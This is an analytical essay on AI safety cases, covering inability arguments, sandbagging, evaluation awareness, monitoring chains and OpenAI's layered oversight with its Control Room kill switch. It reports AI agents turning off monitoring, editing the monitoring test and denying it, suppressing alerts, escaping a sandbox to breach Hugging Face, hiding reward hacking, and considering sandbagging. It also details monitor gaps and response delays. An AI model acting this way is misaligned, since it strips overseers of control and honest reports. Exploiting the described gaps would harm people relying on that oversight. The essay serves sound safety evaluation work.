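The test results would matter less if a model could cause severe harm without much stealth. One claim in the safety case is that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the stated support for it is "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph about the historical record of employee oversight. They looked for counterexamples and found two particularly clear ones.

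On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. By one estimate, losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more. The other example is Knight Capital's faulty software deployment of 2012, described in the previous section. At both companies, a single change went through a privileged channel and ordinary controls failed to stop it, so no deception was needed to cause the harm.

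How much these examples prove depends on what counts as severe. The safety case did not define the term, so the reviewers adopted a threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. CrowdStrike's outage meets that threshold, but Knight Capital's loss of about $460 million does not. In other work, Google DeepMind has described severe harms as events that "significantly harm humanity" without setting a threshold, and it could argue that neither incident qualifies.

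It could also object that both were accidents, while its case is about scheming. This objection is weaker, because ordinary controls that can let through a disastrous mistake can also let through a similar change made on purpose. A saboteur would have to know which change would do the damage and make it look like an honest error, but that takes far less stealth than the most skilled humans have. The incidents are strong evidence against the stealth threshold. They are much weaker evidence about situational awareness, since a deliberate saboteur needs to understand where it is and what it can affect.

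The reviewers checked the literature that the company had cited as expert consensus on that second capability. They concluded that it supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but does not establish how much is enough. A developer that sets its threshold at "basic" awareness has to explain what a model below that threshold would be unable to do.

### The three counter-cases and the developer's response

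The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion, not that severe harm will occur.

In the counter-case about testing, the reviewers argue that behavioural tests alone cannot support a claim this serious. Safety engineers typically look for failure probabilities of around one in a billion when a failure could be catastrophic, and the reviewers say that no known method can demonstrate this by testing a system only from the outside. They add that behavioural tests cannot distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it but does not act on it. They would also want other evidence, such as findings from examining the model's internal workings.

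Another counter-case concerns human oversight, which supports the stealth threshold. Google DeepMind also does not say how quickly supervisors can intervene or who can shut the model down. The reviewers doubt that people would supervise AI agents as well as they supervise colleagues. Agents produce more work than people can read, and a fault in one model appears in every copy at once.

The remaining objection is that test results depend on the company's processes as well as on the model. Good results for one version of a model may not hold for the next unless the company controls its updates. The results are also only as reliable as the testing software, which an internally deployed model might help to write. For similar reasons, companies in aviation and nuclear power have to provide evidence about their procedures, staff and safety culture as well as the machine.

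Google DeepMind clarified the meaning of its top claim before the review began and had an opportunity to comment on a draft near the end. The published review contains no reply from the company. The safety case had already listed many of the reviewers' doubts, including that its tests might be too hard or too specific, that it had compared the models with very few people, and that an AI agent might act faster than a human supervisor. The reviewers complain that it left these doubts open, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why the risk was acceptable.

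They could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research, so they judged it by the stricter standard of a deployment decision. That standard would be harsh for a research demonstration, but it is fair here because people have since relied on the argument. Google DeepMind later used it to discount the deceptive behaviour of Gemini 3 Pro, and Barrett and colleagues reused it for RobotCorp because customers have few other safety cases to build on.

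### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Test results can mislead because the testers made mistakes, but also because the system underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model with very dangerous cyber abilities that deliberately fails its tests so that its developer rates it as a medium risk. They note that research had already shown AI agents strategically pretending to be less capable than they were.

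Evaluation awareness means a system recognises that it is being tested. It makes sandbagging possible but does not imply it. A model may notice that a scenario is artificial and try its best anyway, as a student does in an exam.

A simple calculation shows how much the mere possibility of sandbagging weakens a test. Suppose that an incapable model always fails, and that a capable model doing its best fails by bad luck 5% of the time. Failure is then 20 times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a capable model would hide its ability. The probability that it fails rises to

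0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335,

and the ratio drops from 20 to about 3. An assessor who began with even odds would have been left with a 5% chance that the model was capable. With possible sandbagging, that chance is 25%. More tests of the same kind would help very little, because a model that hides its ability in one may hide it in all of them. Even a perfect set of tests could not raise the ratio above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

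These figures are invented. Nobody knows the true chance that a particular model is sandbagging, but it probably varies between models. A model too simple to recognise a test has no reason to fail it deliberately, so its low score is trustworthy. To sandbag convincingly, a model needs situational awareness and some stealth, which are the capabilities Google DeepMind was testing for. Its tests are therefore most reliable for models that are clearly harmless and least reliable for models near the threshold. The reviewers say that such tests are valid only for a limited time, and that the safety case does not show that its own tests are still valid.

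Google DeepMind looked for sandbagging in Gemini 3 Pro by running automated checks on samples from every risk area and having staff read transcripts from the misalignment and AI research tests. The staff found several cases in which the model clearly recognised that it was a language model in an artificial environment. In one, it wrote that the task was probably a test of its ability to change its own constraints. In a stealth challenge, after its outputs had twice aroused suspicion, it considered whether to "sandbag" and complete only its ordinary tasks, but decided to continue with the secret goal it had been given. The staff found no examples of actual sandbagging.

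This evidence is useful, but it also reveals a problem with the scores. Gemini 3 Pro failed 8 of the 11 awareness challenges, even though it recognized during some of the tests that it was being tested. This supports the reviewers' point that a model can be aware of its situation without acting on that awareness.

The search for sandbagging also depends on whether a model's written reasoning reveals its intentions. In automated ratings, 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts were judged comprehensible and 99.85% informative about its output. Google DeepMind also says that its training methods should not encourage the model to write reasoning with a hidden meaning. The ratings are somewhat reassuring, but a comprehensible transcript can still leave out a reason, and the ratings were not designed to detect omissions.

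One of the main claims in Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) is that its model had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks, but Anthropic adds, "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." Anthropic also considered whether deception could have distorted its picture of the model's goals. One reason it gave for thinking this had not happened was the model's limited capability for subtle reasoning about evaluation. That is also an inability claim, and it needs tests that the model has not manipulated.

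Evidence from 2026 makes it harder to correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models behave better when they know they are being watched. According to a reader's summary in the discussion of *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, awareness sometimes made models act more safely and sometimes less safely. In some cases, a model concluded that it was being tested on its deception skills and ought to pass. The same reader reports that models committed less sabotage when investigators removed phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from their instructions. A model that tries to pass is useful for a capability test, but testers cannot tell in advance which conclusion a model will draw.

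Testers can make sandbagging harder. They can train the model on the proxy tasks, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, so that to sandbag, it would have to keep failing while training rewards success. This works less well if the model never succeeds, because there is then nothing to reward. Testers can also compare a model's scores with those of its predecessors and similar models, and investigate unexpectedly low results. Gemini 3 Pro's decline on one stealth challenge deserves such an investigation, although a change in training could easily explain it.

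### How far the argument reaches in late 2026

In 2024, Balesni and colleagues judged that the most advanced models were close to being able to reason in the way scheming requires. Google DeepMind still reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the company's critical levels. Its newest model, Argon, was announced at the end of September 2026. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the company says in its safety assessment summary that it cannot rule out that the model has reached various thresholds. He also reports that Argon's evaluation awareness is much higher, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separately discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

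A developer that "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability no longer has enough evidence to claim that the model lacks it, and has to justify deployment in some other way. This doesn't establish that the model is dangerous. Under the policy that Google DeepMind (2025) announced that September, a model that reaches a relevant critical level needs a safety case review before external launch, including a detailed analysis of how the company has reduced the risk. The company extended the requirement to large internal deployments of models that reach the critical levels for AI research.

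Google DeepMind has also changed how it classifies stealth and situational awareness, the two capabilities in its scheming case. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026 on the company's *Frontier Safety* page, lists them under a "Tracked Capability Level", separate from the critical levels for AI research. The company says it monitors Argon's reasoning and actions and stops execution when necessary. This control measure would be largely unnecessary if the company were confident that the model could not scheme.

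Inability arguments remain useful for smaller models and for specific harms. A company that uses a small model to sort invoices may be able to show, with a good margin, that the model cannot plan a cyberattack. The developer of a leading model may have strong evidence that it lacks one dangerous capability, even if the developer can no longer rule out another. But the broad claim that a leading model could not cause severe harm even if it tried has become much harder to defend.

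Even the strongest models may be unable to combine some of their abilities. thezvi reports that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, and that the model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but then performs worse on hard tasks. Argon might therefore be incapable of a harm that required both concealment and its best reasoning, even if it could manage each separately. To rely on this argument, a developer would have to show that the harm does require reasoning that good, and that concealment worsens the next model's performance at least as much.

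## What evidence shows that oversight is present and works?

A developer that can no longer show that its model is incapable of serious harm has to rely on the oversight claim. That claim holds only if four things happen in order: oversight covers the activity, the monitor flags the harmful action, someone responds in time, and the response stops the action. Showing that a monitor is attached to the model therefore does not establish the claim.

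Every link in this chain can let some harmful actions through. Suppose that oversight has 98% coverage, the monitor flags 95% of the harmful actions it examines, and staff respond in time to 90% of the actions it flags. If a timely response always works, the share of harmful actions stopped is

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.84.

Out of 1,000 harmful actions, 20 would take place outside the monitor's coverage, the monitor would miss 49, and staff would respond too late to 93. Staff would stop the other 838. Slow responses would let through more harmful actions than gaps in coverage and missed detections combined. A monitor that caught every harmful action within its coverage would raise the share stopped only to about 88%, while timely responses to 99% of flagged actions would raise it to about 92%.

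What the company does after catching an agent also matters. If the company let the agent keep working, the agent would have an 83% chance of getting at least one of ten independent attempts through. If the company shut the agent down the first time it was caught, the agent could succeed only on its first attempt, which would have a 16% chance of getting through.

Written out in full, the calculation is

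P(stopped) = P(covered) × P(flagged | covered) × P(timely response | flagged) × P(response works | timely response).

The multiplication is correct only if the developer measures each figure on the harmful actions that reached that link. Companies usually measure something easier. A company may know that it monitors 98% of a model's activity, but this covers at least 98% of harmful actions only if they are no more common in the unmonitored 2%. If 30% of harmful actions happened there, the share stopped would fall from 84% to about 60%, even with the same monitor and staff. Similarly, response rates measured in drills where the alarm sounds immediately will be too high for slow attacks that the monitor flags only near the end.

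### Showing that the activity is covered

The basic evidence for coverage is an inventory of every place where the model runs, including training, tests, staff tools and customer products. For each, the inventory should record whether a monitor is attached, what information the monitor receives and who gets its alerts. An inventory compiled by asking each team will leave out whatever the teams forgot. The company can check it against an independent record, such as the logs of the servers that run the model, and investigate any output that didn't come from a listed place.

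OpenAI has built a register of this kind, called Control Room, into its research infrastructure, and announced it in November 2026. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job needs an ID from Control Room to get any output from a model, and a job in which the model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the servers refuse all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, adds that this refusal already applied to research on the most capable models and would soon extend to the rest. OpenAI also checks continuously for models running outside the system.

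Enforced registration is much better evidence than a survey, because unregistered jobs do not run. But it shows only that the company knows about a job, not that a working monitor is attached, and monitoring can change after approval. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), OpenAI found several cases in which one of its agents, while still monitored itself, launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. OpenAI responded by having its automatic reviewer block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload and to terminate any workload that does not meet the requirement.

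Help Net Security describes another case in which an agent removed a monitor while moving some software. The agent also altered the automated test that was supposed to guarantee monitoring, and it denied removing the monitor when the user asked. Neither a passing test nor the agent's answer would have shown that the monitor was in place, so evidence of coverage has to come from something the monitored agent cannot edit.

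### How many tests a low miss rate requires

The most direct way to measure a monitor's miss rate is to plant harmful actions among ordinary ones and count how many it misses. Testers know the right answer for each planted case, but they seldom know it for real activity.

Suppose the monitor flags every one of n planted actions. If its true miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

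(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If oversight misses nothing in 300 tests, the result supports a miss rate below about 1%. Supporting the 95% detection rate in the example would take about 60 tests without a miss, and supporting a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000. A single miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

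Independent tests are harder to get than a large number of tests. If testers write ten attacks and produce 30 variants of each, a monitor that catches one variant of an attack will probably catch the others. The 300 results then provide little more evidence than ten independent tests would, and ten tests without a miss support an upper limit on the miss rate of about 26%.

The tests also have to represent the harmful actions the agent would really take. Staff may plant cruder sabotage than the agent would write, and evaluation awareness can distort these tests as it does capability tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports the unexpected result that models that often reasoned about what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for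 comparing models. OpenAI also warns that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. If so, the 3/n limit holds only for the kind of behaviour the tests produced, and a developer has to argue separately that real misbehaviour would look similar.

### Evidence from real activity

Real incidents avoid the problem of artificial tests, but a company usually knows only about the incidents that somebody noticed. LLMBase reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents, described in March 2026, had flagged every interaction that employees independently reported. This result probably overstates the monitor's overall detection rate, because employees were more likely to notice obvious misbehaviour, which is also the easiest for a monitor to catch. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure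 how often the monitor missed misbehaviour in open-ended real use.

A company can also replay old incidents through a new monitor. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model for long tasks that misbehaved in ways the company had not anticipated in testing. OpenAI paused access, added a monitor that examined the whole sequence of the model's actions, and then replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Replays have a great advantage over planted cases because the misbehaviour is real. But if engineers designed the monitor with those incidents in mind, success on them is weak evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar one.

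To find harmful actions that nobody noticed, a company has to review a random sample of the actions its monitor did not flag. If reviewers find nothing harmful in 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged actions, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 unflagged actions is harmful. This result is easily misread as showing that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful actions. If an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor misses all 100, an audit of 3,000 unflagged actions still has a 74% chance of finding nothing harmful.

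Random audits can find common failures but often miss rare ones. For rare and severe harm, planted cases provide far more information per hour of work, because every case tests the monitor. Audits are mainly useful for finding kinds of misbehaviour that the people planting the cases had not considered.

### Showing that the response works

An alert doesn't prevent anything until someone acts on it. In a separate episode described by Help Net Security, an agent suppressed a monitor's alerts. Coverage and detection were intact, and the monitor kept recording its findings, but no human received a warning. The number of flagged actions therefore can't be used as a measure of how many were stopped.

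Response drills measure what happens after an alert. The company triggers a realistic alert without warning the staff on duty, then records when someone opens it, when they decide what to do and when the activity stops. Some drills should take place at night and some during a flood of false alarms, because testing only one alert on a quiet afternoon measures staff at their best. A drill should also include an alert that is hard to interpret, since people can respond within minutes and still spend hours deciding whether the problem is real.

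In September, an OpenAI model in training got round its internet restrictions. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run did not stop automatically as it was supposed to. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later, so reporting only the detection time would have made the oversight look successful.

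Logs support all the other evidence. To establish what an agent did, when the alert arrived and who responded, investigators need records that neither the agent nor a careless employee could have changed. A common method is to send each entry immediately to a separate machine that accepts new entries but does not let anyone alter old ones. Each entry can also include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that if someone changes an entry later, the codes no longer match. Even accurate logs can be incomplete, because they contain only what the company chose to record.

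### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI described one oversight system in unusual detail in several posts between August and November 2026. It expanded the system after its agents escaped a cybersecurity test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. All figures for the system's speed, coverage and cost come from OpenAI itself.

Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report in Spanish, says that the misalignment monitors were not active in the test where the July incident began. It says that in October OpenAI monitored every reinforcement learning (training by reward) run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it released in September. OpenAI also monitored all internal use of Codex, its coding agent,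 and most workloads for somewhat weaker models. It would have to state what share of those weaker models' workloads it monitored before anyone could put a figure on the first link of the chain.

The system has four layers, according to NDTV Profit's account of a post that OpenAI published on 29 October. Each layer costs more to run and handles fewer cases than the one before.

| Layer | What does the checking | What it examines |
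|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes, which are small and cheap classifiers | Patterns in the model's internal activity |
| 1 | A reviewer built on an AI model | The agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools |
| 2 | An AI investigator that can run code in isolation | The agent's longer history and the purpose of its task |
| 3 | A further automated investigation, for sensitive work | Network logs and other records from outside the conversation |

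OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms. It also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. OpenAI doesn't use the probes on internal Codex use or on reinforcement learning runs for the most capable models, which NDTV Profit attributes to "the sensitivity of the probes". All activity from these workloads goes to the AI reviewer instead, so they get more scrutiny.

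The 5% sample is a random audit, so each harmful action that the probes miss has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. The probes would have to miss 14 such actions before the sample was more likely than not to include one, and 59 before the chance reached 95%. The reviewer would then have to recognise the action as harmful. The sample can reveal a widespread blind spot in OpenAI's probes, but it offers little protection against a single catastrophic act. It also does not show how often the reviewer misses harmful actions.

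Checking the agent's conversation against network logs is also valuable because an agent's account of its work may be incomplete or false, as the denial about the removed monitor shows. A network log records a connection whether or not the agent mentions it.

OpenAI has also set deadlines for the response. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, sets a target of 30 minutes between the system identifying a concern and issuing an alert. If staff cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, they are expected to pause the activity. NDTV Profit reported that by the end of October, high-priority alerts typically reached staff within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts could pause a workload automatically.

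OpenAI says that once a person or a monitor has decided to stop a job, Control Room blocks further output from the model within 35 seconds. The delay comes from the way OpenAI's servers store permissions. Control Room does not depend on the job's own code, which differs between research teams and changes often. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may keep running without the model, so whatever the model started may not stop within 35 seconds. OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room and no figures on how often the company has used it.

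The 35 seconds needed to stop the agent are a small part of the total response time. OpenAI checks internal Codex use at the end of each turn and is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Under that schedule, an action just after a check could go unchecked for 30 minutes. Adding 15 minutes for the alert to reach staff, 30 minutes for their decision and 35 seconds for the stop gives about 76 minutes, not counting the time the automated layers take to reach a conclusion. The total is rough because the figures come from different months and an automatic pause would be much faster. A 76-minute response would be quick enough to stop an attack that takes days, but too slow to prevent an agent from deleting a database.

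Monitoring a model takes OpenAI roughly 20% as much computing power as running it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total computing it monitors, so the full overhead is unknown. This overhead explains the layered design and gives any developer a reason to leave cheap or apparently safe work unmonitored.

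Outside the company, OpenAI monitors some customers' use of its most capable models, but NDTV Profit reports that it does not routinely pass the cases it flags to its own human reviewers. Instead, where the product supports it, the system pauses the conversation and asks the user to review it, and business customers can send alerts to their own security teams. A safety case for a customer such as RobotCorp would need evidence about the customer's staff, because OpenAI's response times would not apply to them.

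### What the replay of the July incident supports

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying behaviour recorded in July. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

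The long margin is the most persuasive part of the result. Staff could have taken ten times as long as the August rule allows and still had most of the 30 hours left, so the conclusion for this attack does not depend on precise estimates of response time.

The replay is very weak evidence of a low miss rate. One success in one test shows only, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 95%. OpenAI had also expanded the system because of this incident, so the replay was not a fresh test. The September alert is better evidence in that respect, because it came during live training and involved an unplanned event. However, it is subject to selection bias, since a company is more likely to learn about escapes its monitors catch than about those they miss.

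The replay also tests only part of the chain. It was run with the monitors on, so it assumes coverage, which failed in July because the monitors were off. It could not test the response either, because the security team was not dealing with a live attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An additional alert would have helped only if the company had handled it better than those signals. The strongest support for assuming better handling would be a drill in which staff received the replayed alert without knowing it was a test.

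### Whether a monitor can follow the model's reasoning

Much of this oversight depends on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that states its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. Monitorability therefore depends on the watched model as well as the monitor, so a monitor that worked on last year's model may do worse on this year's.

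OpenAI has released test data and code so that other developers can measure monitorability too. Its metric is g-mean². In statistics, the square of the g-mean is usually the share of bad cases that a classifier flags multiplied by the share of good cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it leaves none of the good cases alone. A monitor that catches 95% of bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of good ones scores 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. A safety case needs the two rates separately, since a missed attack and a false alarm have very different consequences.

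When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, as The Stack quotes it, describes "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the chain of thought, which was lower across most output lengths. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. Forkast reports that its score for this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

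In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. These tests measure Astra's ability to evade monitoring, not its propensity to do so, but a safety case like RobotCorp's depends on the ability. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It concludes that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model that has to reason at length in writing leaves text that monitors can read. If that is correct, a developer should report separate miss rates for easy and hard tasks, because a single average could hide poor detection on easy ones.

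OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This could mean that Astra misbehaved half as often, or that it misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor caught half as much. A real improvement is more likely, because such a large decline in detection would be surprising and other OpenAI alignment tests also suggest an improvement. Still, the decline in monitorability makes the comparison less reliable, and planted cases for both models would help distinguish less misbehaviour from weaker detection.

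Training can reduce monitorability further. If a developer lowers a model's reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to stop revealing it. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit flaws in their rewards while concealing this from their written reasoning. When a monitor flags something during training, OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. This gives up a chance to train the misconduct away directly, but makes the model less likely to learn to deceive the monitor.

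A model's architecture may also affect oversight. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work before writing anything down. Several outside experts told Fortune they were alarmed, chiefly because they expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. If future models write down less of their reasoning, monitors will have to rely more on the models' actions and on activation probes. OpenAI has not yet established how well these probes detect unfamiliar misbehaviour.

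## When can the two probabilities be multiplied?

Suppose a developer has put a figure on each half of its argument. It thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is capable of the harm and a 2% chance that oversight would fail to stop an attempt. It is tempting to multiply the two and report a 0.1% risk of joint failure. That is correct only if the two conditions are independent, meaning that learning that the model is capable would not change anyone's estimate for oversight. With C for "capable" and F for "oversight fails", the general rule is

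P(C ∧ F) = P(C) × P(F | C).

The developer therefore needs to know the chance that oversight fails *if the model is capable*. If that chance is 40%, the joint risk is 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%, which is twenty times higher.

Both answers are compatible with the original 5% and 2%. The table divides 1,000 equally likely situations both ways. For an incapable model, "oversight fails" means oversight would miss a clumsy attempt.

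| | Capable, oversight fails | Capable, oversight works | Incapable, oversight fails | Incapable, oversight works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 49 | 19 | 931 |
| Oversight fails 40% of the time if the model is capable | 20 | 30 | 0 | 950 |

In both rows the model is capable in 50 situations and oversight fails in 20. In the lower row, every failure of oversight coincides with a capable model. Nothing could be worse than this, because a combination of two conditions cannot be more common than the rarer of them:

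P(C ∧ F) ≤ min(P(C), P(F)).

This bound needs no assumption about how the conditions are related, so a cautious developer could simply report 2%.

Even the 2% bound holds only if the oversight failure rate covers capable and incapable models in the right proportions. Developers test monitors against the models they have, and all of those may be incapable of the harm. The 2% would then be P(F | ¬C), which puts no limit on P(F | C). If oversight failed every time against a capable model, the joint risk could be as high as 5%.

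### An unknown fact and a frequency

The two percentages also express different kinds of uncertainty. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, distinguish "aleatory" uncertainty, which is in the world, from "epistemic" uncertainty, which is about the world. Nobody can predict the next toss of a coin, however well they know the coin, so that uncertainty is aleatory. Uncertainty about whether the coin is fair is epistemic, because people can learn the answer by tossing it many times.

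A monitor's miss rate is a frequency, like the coin's share of heads. The 5% for capability instead measures how unsure the assessor is, because a particular model with particular tools either can cause the harm or cannot.

This matters when a model can make more than one attempt. Suppose the monitor misses 2% of attempts whatever the model's capability, and the model makes 100 independent attempts without anyone shutting it down. An assessor who treated 0.1% as the risk of each attempt would calculate a 9.5% chance of at least one joint failure. But attempts can succeed only if the model is capable, which has a 5% probability. If it is, there is an 87% chance that at least one attempt gets past the monitor, so the overall risk is 5% of 87%, or about 4.3%. More attempts cannot raise it above 5%.

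The correct figure is lower, but the risk is concentrated in the case where the model is capable. If a company runs the same model at 20 sites, a 5% chance of capability means a 5% chance that all 20 sites have a dangerous model and a 95% chance that none does, not that about one site has a dangerous model.

Planting more attacks gives the developer a better estimate of the miss rate but leaves the 5% unchanged. More capability tests can reduce the 5%, until most of what is left comes from doubts about the tests themselves, such as possible sandbagging. Neither kind of test alone shows how the miss rate changes with capability. To learn that, the developer has to test the same monitor against models of different strengths.

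### Programs written separately, failing together

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and the system follows the majority output. If each program fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, a given pair of programs will fail together on one input in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Programs had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

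Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 127 such inputs. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This second fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases.

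Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the researchers accused them of misdescribing it. They had studied one small application, and they concluded that the method may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, not that it never works.

Programs written by AI coding agents also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave agents the same specification and obtained 48 programs that passed the admission test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while independence predicted 115. The programs came from five agent systems and used three programming languages, but some that differed in both system and language failed on exactly the same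 inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

Redundancy still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. A vote can correct one program's mistake only if neither of the other two makes the same mistake.

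Independence is also very hard to prove by testing. If two monitors each miss one attack in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same attack one time in a million. By the 3/n rule used earlier for miss rates, a developer would need about three million planted attacks without a joint miss to support that figure. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability levels that life-critical systems need.

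### Why separate work does not make failures independent

Two models from the 1980s, one by Eckhardt and Lee and the other by Littlewood and Miller, explain these results by variation in how hard the inputs are. Some inputs are hard for everyone. If one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so another program is more likely to fail too.

Suppose separate teams build two monitors. Both catch all of the 90% of harmful actions that are easy to recognise, and each independently misses 20% of the other 10%. Each monitor therefore misses 2% of harmful actions overall, and multiplying the two rates would give a joint miss rate of 0.04%. The actual joint miss rate is 10% × 20% × 20% = 0.4%, ten times as high. The monitors' failures are independent on each individual action but correlated overall, because the same actions are difficult for both.

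Let θ_A be the chance that a program produced by method A fails on a given input, and θ_B the same for method B. Both vary from input to input. Littlewood and Miller's result, as Littlewood and Rushby give it, is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both programs come from the same method, so the covariance is the variance of difficulty across inputs and cannot be negative. It is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. With two different methods, the covariance can be negative. If each monitor above had trouble only with actions that were easy for the other, the two would never miss the same action, which is better than independence.

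This explains why having teams work in different ways is more useful than only keeping them apart. But separation alone still has some guaranteed value on average. *The Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 2001) shows this with a model of programming mistakes in which fault i has a probability pᵢ of surviving in a finished program and a probability qᵢ of being triggered by an input. The average chance that one program fails is the sum of pᵢqᵢ. Two separately written programs fail together only if both contain the fault, so the average chance of joint failure is the sum of pᵢ²qᵢ. If no fault has more than a 10% chance of surviving, adding the second program therefore reduces the average chance of failure at least tenfold. Nobody can measure these probabilities in practice, and the result is an average over all the pairs of programs that teams might have written, so a particular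 pair may do much worse.

Capability and oversight failures both depend on the model's skill, which the assessor does not know exactly. A more skilful model is more likely to be able to cause the harm and more likely to get past the monitor. When both probabilities rise with skill, their covariance is positive or zero. If nothing else links the two failures, the joint risk is then at least the product of their probabilities, so a developer who multiplies them is making an optimistic assumption.

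### Setting aside a share for common causes

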